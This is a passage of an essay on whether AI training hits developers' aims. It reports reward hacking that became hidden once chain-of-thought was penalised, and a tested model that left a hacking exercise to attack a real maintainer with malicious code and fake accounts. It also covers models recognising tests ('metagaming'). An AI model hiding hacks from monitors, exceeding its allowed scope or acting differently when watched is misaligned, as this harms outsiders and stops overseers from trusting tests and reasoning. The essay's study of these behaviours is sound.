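For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned 89 in its reasoning and did not mention 11. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 by the end, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. The number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen fewer mentions and thought the training was working.

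This was a small run and was not used in any model Google released. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The failure was quite predictable, since the model learned to avoid what the penalty could detect. But unlike the failure of the agent that ran past the coin, this one also became harder for developers to notice.

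### An attack that nobody asked for

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case the model instead targeted a real, unrelated software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

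Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate does not indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why the model had attacked. They added more and more evidence to the model's notes on its earlier work that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked separately, the model increasingly answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone, but it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 such edits. When they also added a section to the notes telling it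 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Carlsmith had granted that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, and Mythos 5 seems to show a similar gap with harm. It could apply the concept of harm correctly when asked, but the concept had little effect on what it did in the middle of a long task. Six of the seven models that AISI tested in this way showed the same gap.

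The model's errors also leaned in one direction. It often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but the researchers found no cases where it gave clearly bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the model probably does it to complete its task, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect. Companies train models to complete tasks, so if the researchers are right, Mythos 5 had learned one of its developers' aims too well and another not well enough.

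To see how common the problem was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six models did so in more than 8%. The rate for Anthropic's later models was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

### Whether the misses are reassuring

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evidence of this kind counts against Yudkowsky and Soares. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite as signs of "alien drives" cases of chatbots that flattered users, cheated on coding tasks or resorted to blackmail in tests. Barnett and his co-authors reply that people do all of these things, so the behaviour is bad but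 human, and that it is also rare.

The essay is right that the misses don't look like random draws. The coin game, the shared bad answers of the fine-tuned models and the one-sided reasoning of Mythos 5 are all evidence for this. The essay came out before the AISI incident, though, and "rare" doesn't describe a model that attacked outsiders in 60% of runs, even in scenarios designed to tempt it. A commenter on the essay made the more basic objection that a superintelligent *person* with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster. In the aim-and-hit model, human-like misses should raise our estimate of the chance that a miss is acceptable far above one in $10^{30}$, but they don't show that the chance is high.

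Barnett and colleagues also think that training gives developers much finer control than evolution had. Natural selection could act on a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where we can predict quite reliably what the child will believe. This is a good reply to arguments that rely on evolution alone. But gradient descent also had direct control of every weight in the CoinRun agent, and that didn't help until the training levels distinguished the coin from the right-hand end.

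Barnett and his co-authors also argue that developers can fix failures as they find them, as engineers did with cars and planes. Language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and corrected them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only while an AI is too weak to resist, and that the methods must then work on the first try with an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and his co-authors doubt the boundary will be so sharp. They note that Microsoft is neither easy to shut down nor able to conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still correct them.

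The coin game and SIGMA support the optimists on this, because in both cases researchers saw that the system had missed its developers' aim and largely corrected the problem. Google's training run supports the pessimists, because training against the problem partly hid it. How much a long middle stage would help therefore depends on whether developers can still see what is going wrong during it.

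Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that trained systems can match their developers' aims, for much the same reason as in their red barn example. They write that many different goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a nice character, and that most of those goals would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard. Barnett and colleagues respond that the same argument applies to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. There are many possible motives for sharing cookies, and most aren't generous, they say, but nobody suspects poison without specific evidence.

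The cookie example shows that counting possible motives is a poor method. If generous colleagues and poisoners are equally likely to offer cookies, the offer doesn't change the odds, and we have to rely on what we believed beforehand. We trust the colleague because many colleagues have brought food before and meant no harm. Barnett and his co-authors point to a similar record for AI in the millions of conversations people have with chatbots every day. Those conversations are strong evidence about how chatbots behave in conversation, but they include no cases in which an AI could have taken power and did not.

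Tests are supposed to show how far trained systems match their developers' aims, but they work less well if models can recognise them. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, and has found it increasing in alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but warns that models may stop writing this reasoning where people can read it.

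Suppose a model behaves well in 100 independent tests. If it recognised none of them as tests, we could be 95% confident that it would misbehave in less than 3% of similar situations. If it recognised 90 and would have behaved well in those regardless of its goals, only the other ten count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 26%. This is why AISI can't say whether Anthropic's later models really improved. The later models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the fall from 60% to almost nothing could reflect better goals, better detection of tests or some of each.

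Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody was there to harm. Mythos 5's behaviour is easier to interpret, because in only 2% of runs it considered that it might be in an alignment test. The original incident is even more informative, because AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and the person on the other end was real.
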